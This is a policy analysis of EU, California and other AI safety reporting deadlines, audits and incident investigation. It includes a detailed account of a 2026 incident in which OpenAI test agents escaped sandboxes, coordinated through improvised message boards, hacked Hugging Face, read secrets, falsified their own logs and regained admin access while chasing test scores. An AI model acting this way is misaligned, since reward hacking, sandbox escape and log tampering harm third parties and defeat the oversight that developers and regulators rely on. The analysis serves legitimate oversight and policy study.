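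In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that explains one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets the deadlines. A signatory first needs a framework, a document explaining how it assesses risks and which it will accept. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the EU market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

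The signatory then carries out a full risk assessment of the model, identifying the risks, testing for them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It records the results in a Model Report, which must explain why the signatory is going ahead and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report also includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test.

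The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith and receives a shorter interim report without delay. If Anthropic had used this extension for Opus 5.5, which it launched on 22 September 2026, the full report could have arrived as late as 13 October, 15 days after Sonnet 5.5 came out.

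Under the code, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. Because the code consists of developers' commitments, it sets no deadline for the AI Office to read what they send.

### Updates, and models no riskier than an earlier one

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible reasons include further training, access to new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident or a near miss. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before users get the changed version. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so.

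This rule covers some versions that a list of launches would omit, but the company decides when it applies. For example, Anthropic's change to Fable 5's biology safeguards would have required a new assessment only if Anthropic had reason to think the change materially weakened its safety case.

The code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Frequent releases make this deadline less useful. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, so its update would have been due on 9 December. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Fable 5 was probably no longer among its most capable models. If so, the six-month deadline no longer applied to Fable 5, even though customers could still use it. An incident could still have required an update.

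A lighter procedure applies to models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have completed the full assessment. The new model must meet three conditions for each risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- On quick benchmarks of general and dangerous skills, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible or harmless gains.
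- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

For a model that qualifies, the developer can skip outside evaluations, six-monthly updates and the public summary of its Model Report. It must still file the report and explain in it why the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

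This resembles the FDA's treatment of planned updates to medical devices, because both depend on comparison with an approved or assessed version. The code seems to guard against small changes adding up by requiring a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment itself. A small, cheap model such as Haiku 5.5 might qualify if a larger Anthropic model had already passed, but a new flagship usually wouldn't because it would score too high.

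### Incident deadlines in the EU

The time a signatory has to report a serious incident depends on the kind of harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

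The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The first report describes what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it, but does not need to explain the cause. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and must submit a final report analyzing the root cause within 60 days of resolving it.

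Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model took part in a serious cyberattack. Its first report is due by 6 March and its first update by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 10 April, it has until 9 June to explain the cause fully. That is 100 days after it learned of the attack, slightly longer than the three months that EU aviation law allows in principle for a final analysis. A company launching models at Anthropic's pace in the second half of 2026 would release about four in those 100 days.

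### California's SB 53

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the transparency report.

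A large developer's framework must describe how the company decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, which gives the company some control over when it must report. Under a rule like this, OpenAI could have decided that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering, was too minor to report.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months by default, but a company can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. Even three months is longer than the average gap between releases in Anthropic's Fable and Mythos line, so a company could start using a model internally and release it before the next summary was due.

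A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The developer may amend it later but doesn't have to explain the cause.

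Few incidents have to be reported under SB 53. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems and caused $100 million in damage but injured nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it, because the law's threshold for catastrophic property damage is more than $1 billion. The developer might have to report the break-in if the model had also deceived it to get around its controls. The EU code would probably require a report of the same break-in within five days.

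### The deadlines side by side

New York's RAISE Act also requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). CalMatters (2025) reported that New York would rewrite much of the law to match California's. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring developers to hire independent auditors.

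| Law or code | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Official approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | New model: framework | Confirmed two weeks before market launch; copy within five business days | AI Office | No |
| EU code | New model: Model Report | By market launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | No |
| EU code | Deliberate change that undermines the safety case | New assessment and updated report before the change reaches users; copy within five business days | AI Office | No |
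| EU code | Most capable models | Update every six months, with exceptions | AI Office | No |
| EU code | Serious incident | Two to 15 days; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Not applicable |
| California SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | Public | No |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in the 24-hour case | Not applicable |
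| California SB 53 | Assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or the company's own reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Duty starts in January 2027 | State officials | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit | From 2028 | Independent auditor | None reported |

### Do the texts set a minimum time between versions?

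Neither the EU nor the California texts require developers to wait a set number of days between releases. But parts of the EU code take time to satisfy, such as the requirement to confirm a framework two weeks before market launch. This requirement mainly delays a company's first model under the code, because a single framework can cover later ones.

The time allowed for testing comes closer to setting a minimum interval between releases. Signatories must give their evaluation teams enough time to prepare, run and analyse their tests, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That is 28 calendar days, slightly longer than the average gap of 25.5 days between Anthropic's launches. A company that fully tested one model at a time could therefore release about 13 a year, compared with roughly 14 at Anthropic's pace. But the code does not stop a company from testing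 two models at once, so one with enough staff could release them a day apart.

The code therefore sets a lead time for each model without limiting how often companies release models. It can still stop a release, because signatories promise to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Each company sets its own risk limits and judges whether its model exceeds them.

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. Even if it does, the code does not require every developer to wait for the result.

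### Developers' own review intervals

Much of the timing depends on the developers' own frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to review theirs at least once a year. The EU code requires a review every 12 months, or sooner if a signatory has reason to think that it isn't following its framework or that the framework is no longer adequate. Between reviews, signatories must also run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training or before more people get access.

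Companies have left themselves a lot of discretion in these documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for an earlier version of its policy, which it rewrote in February 2026 as version 3. The scores cover only written commitments, and actual practice could be better or worse.

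Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had missed a deadline worded this way. Some commitments had also become weaker over time without a clear explanation. The new rules address these unexplained changes more directly. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires developers to send the AI Office a dated log of changes.

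SB 53 also gives large developers an incentive to keep their review commitments vague. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, so a company that promises a full review every 60 days takes on more legal risk than one that promises reviews "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a breach.

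### What the EU has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Stan puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

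The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which observes that they were more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

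In October Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety measures. If Mondaq's account is right, many of those replies were probably about training data and copyright. Arab48 added that a request does not in itself mean a company has broken the law.

The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, about six weeks after it sent the requests. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in the meantime. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model. In September, the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

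### Who reads the filings

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough people. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the chapter, they praised the staff but said that constant urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200.

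The experts assumed that the safety chapter would apply to between five and 15 developers. If each released models as often as Anthropic and filed a separate report for every launch, the AI Office would receive between 70 and 210 Model Reports a year. By a rough calculation, a unit of 100 could then spend between about six and 17 months of one person's working time on each report. The staff would also have to handle updates, incidents, information requests and the Commission's own tests, but the workload looks far more manageable than the roughly 9,000 occurrence reports that an average European aviation authority submits each year.

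Getting a useful answer quickly would be harder. To finish a report before the next release, several people would have to work on it together, and they would need the technical skill to notice a missing test. The experts said the AI Office would have to recruit faster and pay technical staff more to compete for such people.

California divides oversight of frontier AI developers among several existing bodies. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the lack of a dedicated regulator.

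More than a year after the law passed, some basic questions about how to implement it were still open. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others, sets out choices for the state, including how detailed company frameworks should be and how to triage information about incidents. The pool of specialists is small. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group OpenAI.

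The public can see little of how California uses the filings. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports, but SB 53 sets no deadline for this. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Until then, the public has no official count of reviewed incidents.

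### The complaint that the rules do too little

Some critics think these duties are too weak to make much difference. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School points out that the law doesn't require companies to keep testing a model after release or to monitor it for drift.

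The first deadlines for reporting incidents are fairly short. Even 15 days is less than the average gap between Anthropic's launches. But a developer can often correct a fault before a report is due. OpenAI, for example, removed its flattering version of GPT-4o in about five days without a regulator's help.

An incident report could do more good if it reached other developers whose models have the same weakness, but California's law does little to ensure this. It lets the state share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention other developers. Those developers may have to wait for the annual summary, while the lead among frontier models changes about seven times a year.

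Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a first step. They argue that governments risk locking in bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait, so a law that produces evidence helps them decide what to do next. That argument depends on someone checking the evidence. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that recent state laws and federal actions all assume there is a public body with deep technical and legal capacity. They say no such body exists and want Congress to create one.

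In September 2026, California passed two laws on independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations under which the state would set safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If adopted, the testing requirement could slow releases in a way that SB 53 does not.

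### The complaint that the rules are a burden

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure and incident reports, which leave developers more room to experiment than rigid technical requirements or approval before release would. The law's direct burden looks light for a company that already writes system cards and risk assessments.

The EU code requires more work, including outside evaluations and a detailed justification for each model. Some of this work could reduce risk even if nobody at the AI Office reads the report, because the company has to test the model and decide whether the risks are acceptable before release. A Model Report submitted three weeks after launch can't improve the decision to launch, but it may help the AI Office decide whether to intervene.

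The experts behind the safety chapter share part of this concern. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the EU's computing threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced models. The lighter procedure for similarly safe models may not help a company trying to catch up, because a developer can use another model as its reference only if it knows that model's design, abilities and safeguards in detail. Anthropic knows this about its own earlier models, but a smaller competitor would rarely know it about Anthropic's.

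## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as an occurrence investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. An aviation investigator would treat this as an occurrence and work out when each event happened, who noticed it, what caused it and whether anyone could have acted sooner. This approach suits the case because OpenAI and a team of outside researchers both published detailed reports on 26 August, 46 days after the intrusion began.

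### From intrusion to disclosure

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out and then compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) supports the end date with evidence from the agents' records and notes that Hugging Face also gives 13 July as the day it cut off access.

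Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely using its own AI, and attributed it to an autonomous agent system. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

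OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, and they had been in touch for three days before they combined it. According to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's own dates are consistent with that account.

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's own systems. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

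### Warnings before 11 July

OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using a shared software server to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the test could continue.

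By late on 4 July the agents had sent the server so much traffic that it failed. OpenAI then discovered that they had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the server, told the server's maker about the flaw the agents had used, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

OpenAI detected part of the problem each time, so the failure was mainly in triage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. As with MCAS at Boeing and the FAA, information never reached the people who needed it.

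OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training runs and tests. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a hindsight estimate, since OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert might not have helped if the person who received it had again let the test continue. A new rule for responders may be more important. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. The FAA had no similar default after the Lion Air crash.

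### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the intrusion ended, and originally had two days on its premises.

They started with records of about 80 agents' work and received about 200 more during that visit. They returned on 5 and 6 August and checked how complete the set was. They could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to agents whose records they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 records, some of which they already had, for a last visit on 15 and 16 August. They could then trace 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set, and they estimate that it covered a little over 90%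 of the activity on the message board.

The extra visits changed the findings. Until mid-August, the investigators did not know that agents had falsified parts of their own records, and they could not follow how hundreds of agents had worked together. A report based on the first two days would have missed both.

The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of their work. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

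### Conclusions about the cause

The trouble began with test tasks that probably had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across one another through the shared server. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and given some of them enough computing time to run for days, which let them take on projects no single agent could have finished.

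By then the agents knew how to work out the answers, but they believed the scoring program would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

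OpenAI describes the motive a little differently. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents were seeking test solutions from Hugging Face's database. In its August account, OpenAI still calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, but adds that in many cases agents kept attacking after they had the answer because of their beliefs about the scoring. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that already has them and is trying to find out how it will be scored.

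OpenAI also looked for causes in training and lists four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Complex cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. In some cases OpenAI's training had rewarded the model for tampering with its surroundings. These training problems are the nearest equivalent to a design fault in an aircraft, and the evidence for them comes from OpenAI's own analysis. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the incident, but CrowdStrike did so as an adviser working with OpenAI's lawyers.

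### What the outside investigators could not establish

The scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. They also could not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

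The dates also limited the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. The formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The warning in May was therefore out of scope, as was the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. An aviation investigator would want to know why staff let the tests continue on 27 June, but the public has only OpenAI's account of this.

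Some uncertainty remained even within the agreed scope, because about 7% of the records contained false entries that agents had created by making one command look like another. Agents had far more opportunity to do this than aircraft crews have to rewrite a flight recorder during a flight. The investigators found only small experiments but could not rule out more skilful tampering. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records or different kinds of tampering. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the difference.

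The records were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and it tended to accept the reasoning of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

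### The Medicare portal

When OpenAI reviewed its agents after the attack, it found another case. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model did not access personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

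On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, saying "Our response here was not good enough." He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI now intends to notify anyone affected before it fully understands what happened. The week before the hearing, it had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

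Some of the delay may have been on the government's side, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

The Medicare access took place eight days before the period that Wijk and colleagues had agreed to examine, so they had no chance to find it. The access is directly relevant to whether the Hugging Face attack was an isolated event.

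### Both cases against aviation's deadlines

The table applies the EU's aviation deadlines to OpenAI. It counts the analysis periods from the day OpenAI told the affected organisation.

| Aviation's limit | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from awareness to first report | Met: alert on 19 July, Hugging Face told on 20 July | Missed: aware in August, government told on 10 September |
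| 30 days for a preliminary analysis | Met: public talk on 5 August, after 16 days | Evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, after 26 days |
| Three months for a final analysis | Met: reports on 26 August, after 37 days | Would fall due on 10 December |

OpenAI gave the talk at Black Hat, a security conference. By 7 August, Willison (2026) had used the video to assemble a public chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had already published a technical post-mortem, which Fortune (2026) discussed on 29 July.

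The Medicare notice was late regardless of when in August OpenAI learned of the access. The delay was ten days if OpenAI learned on August 31 and 40 days if it learned on August 1. The government heard about the access 84 days after it happened. If aviation's three-month period for a final analysis were counted from the event, it would have been nearly over by then.

The Hugging Face result looks good partly because of when the count starts. If the count had started around 26 May, when OpenAI's internal team saw the message board and the unauthorised internet access, a first report would have been due by 29 May and a preliminary analysis by 25 June, 16 days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The final analysis would have been due on 26 August, the day the reports came out. Aviation's rules would not necessarily have required this earlier start, since the 72 hours begin only when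 someone recognises that an event is reportable.

### Models released or trained before the findings arrived

The reports came 46 days after the intrusion began, slightly less than the median 49 days a model spends at the top of Epoch's index. Several models were in training or being prepared for release during that time. The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Model | Status between 11 July and 26 August | Could the findings still affect it? |
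|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main research model | In testing until OpenAI shut it down | Only through models that follow it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Already in public use | Yes, through safeguards and instructions |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not yet released | Yes, before release |
| Opus 5 | Released by Anthropic on 24 July | Only after release |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Released by Anthropic on 1 September | Little time before release |

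The findings mattered most for Astra. On 19 July, another internal model from Astra's family used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI points out that this model had different later-stage training from Astra, but it still delayed some of its largest training runs, tightened its sandboxes and raised its requirements for how models behave throughout development.

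Anthropic released Opus 5 three days after OpenAI admitted its involvement, and more than a month before anyone outside OpenAI could read a full account of the cause. Anthropic could still use the news to look for similar breaches. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had since searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

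Much of what went wrong concerned OpenAI's procedures. Findings about them stay relevant longer than a measurement of one model, because a rule that lets tests continue after a serious alert can cause the same trouble with the next model.

### The case for an independent investigator

Aviation accident investigators have their own legal powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), for example, is separate from manufacturers and the FAA, and can demand evidence and publish its findings without a manufacturer's approval. Wijk and colleagues could do neither. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the records and could redact the report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted "NTSB-level access", with a law to require it after serious incidents if companies won't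 grant it.

The investigators are more positive. They praise OpenAI for inviting them while its own inquiry was still under way and for sharing unredacted records, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. But they also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and say this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to consider whether criticism might prevent future invitations.

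Legal powers could also slow an investigation. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash took 361 days, and a company facing a compulsory inquiry might let its lawyers decide what to hand over. METR's proposal addresses part of this problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that METR would accept a narrower initial one to establish the basic facts sooner.

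An agency would need technical resources as well as legal powers. OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens, or fragments of text, per minute on their last visit, and gave them a version of its model without cyber safeguards. A public investigator would need comparable computing power and a model that the company under investigation didn't control. Without these, it might be able to read only a fraction of the records it obtained.

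A duty to report, with the identity protection that aviation gives people who report, would address an earlier stage. OpenAI staff saw the message board in May and June, but such a duty would have helped only if they had recognised the board as dangerous. Aviation reduces this problem by listing the kinds of event that people must report. OpenAI is now drafting a similar list of behaviours that its staff would have to escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

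A shared database would let other developers learn from such reports. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards, the behaviour that OpenAI's responders failed to understand in June. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is a partial model. OpenAI reported the flaws in the shared server to its maker, and at least one was added to the catalogue. Developers could record agents' behaviour in the same way, describing the test, the warning signs and the response that failed. The incident reports that the EU and California already require could supply some of the entries.

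Australia has come closest to officially investigating these events. Its government launched a taskforce on the breaches and is considering further regulation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had earlier announced an AI office to coordinate oversight. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. The taskforce has a narrower job than a permanent accident investigator, and it will depend heavily on OpenAI for evidence of what the agents did and why.

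## Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had to agree terms with OpenAI first, and started more than two weeks after the attack ended. An auditor with standing access could begin sooner and might notice trouble earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, sets out how such auditors could work. It defines an audit as a rigorous check by outsiders who can see a company's confidential information. The auditors verify the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

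### Matching reviews to the rate of change

An auditor can assess a company's well-protected public product correctly and still misjudge the company, which may also have a riskier internal model with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

Nobody could repeat such an examination for every launch, so the proposal sets a different pace for each part of the work:

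- Auditors review governance, safety culture, incident response and security in depth once or twice a year.
- A training run, a release, further training of a model or an incident triggers a review of that event.
- Software continuously checks how the model behaves, how the company has configured it and how people use it, and raises an alert when something moves outside the certified limits.

On this schedule, Anthropic's launches between June and November 2026 would have triggered seven release reviews but only one or two deep reviews of the company. The deep reviews would still matter, because testing the latest model would not reveal weak procedures like OpenAI's before the Hugging Face attack.

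### Four levels of assurance

The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are rough estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Readiness, judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with the option to switch off its safety classifiers; some internal documents; key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Possible already |
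| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and past incidents; staff across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; safety-related internal messages; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
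| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. They can find a dangerous ability that standard tests reveal, but they would miss a model the company had not mentioned. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. These checks would expose carelessness or cherry-picked results, but probably not a sustained effort to deceive.

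AAL-3 should detect most concealment. AAL-4 should hold up even against a well-resourced company determined to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe.

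### A three-week audit of a six-week model

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March and its successor six weeks later, on 12 April. An AAL-1 auditor starts on release day and tests for three weeks. The company then takes a week to check the report for errors and confidential material, so the report comes out on 29 March. It describes the developer's newest model for 14 days, a third of the time between the two releases. At the proposal's prices, the audit costs between $21,000 and $43,000 for each of those 14 days.

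Starting earlier would help more than working faster. If the auditor began four weeks before the launch, the report would be ready on 1 March and cover all 42 days. But the developer might still be adjusting the model during the audit, and AAL-1 doesn't include the check that the tested version matches the released one.

After 12 April, the report still applies to the old model but provides little evidence about its successor. Brundage and colleagues warn that AAL-1 conclusions have a "short half-life".

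A developer that kept to this schedule would need almost nine audits a year, at a total cost of about $2.6 million to $5.2 million. That is roughly the proposal's estimate for permanent oversight at AAL-3. When models change this fast, repeated shallow audits may therefore save little money over a deep, continuous audit. The estimates are too rough to be sure, and nobody could yet buy an AAL-3 audit in January 2026.

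### Live certification

Readers of an audit report can't tell from it whether the system has changed since the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose live certification, in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safeguards and how customers access the model. When one of those conditions changes materially, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed the change. The company should tell auditors about changes before making them. A simpler alternative is a certificate that expires on a fixed date.

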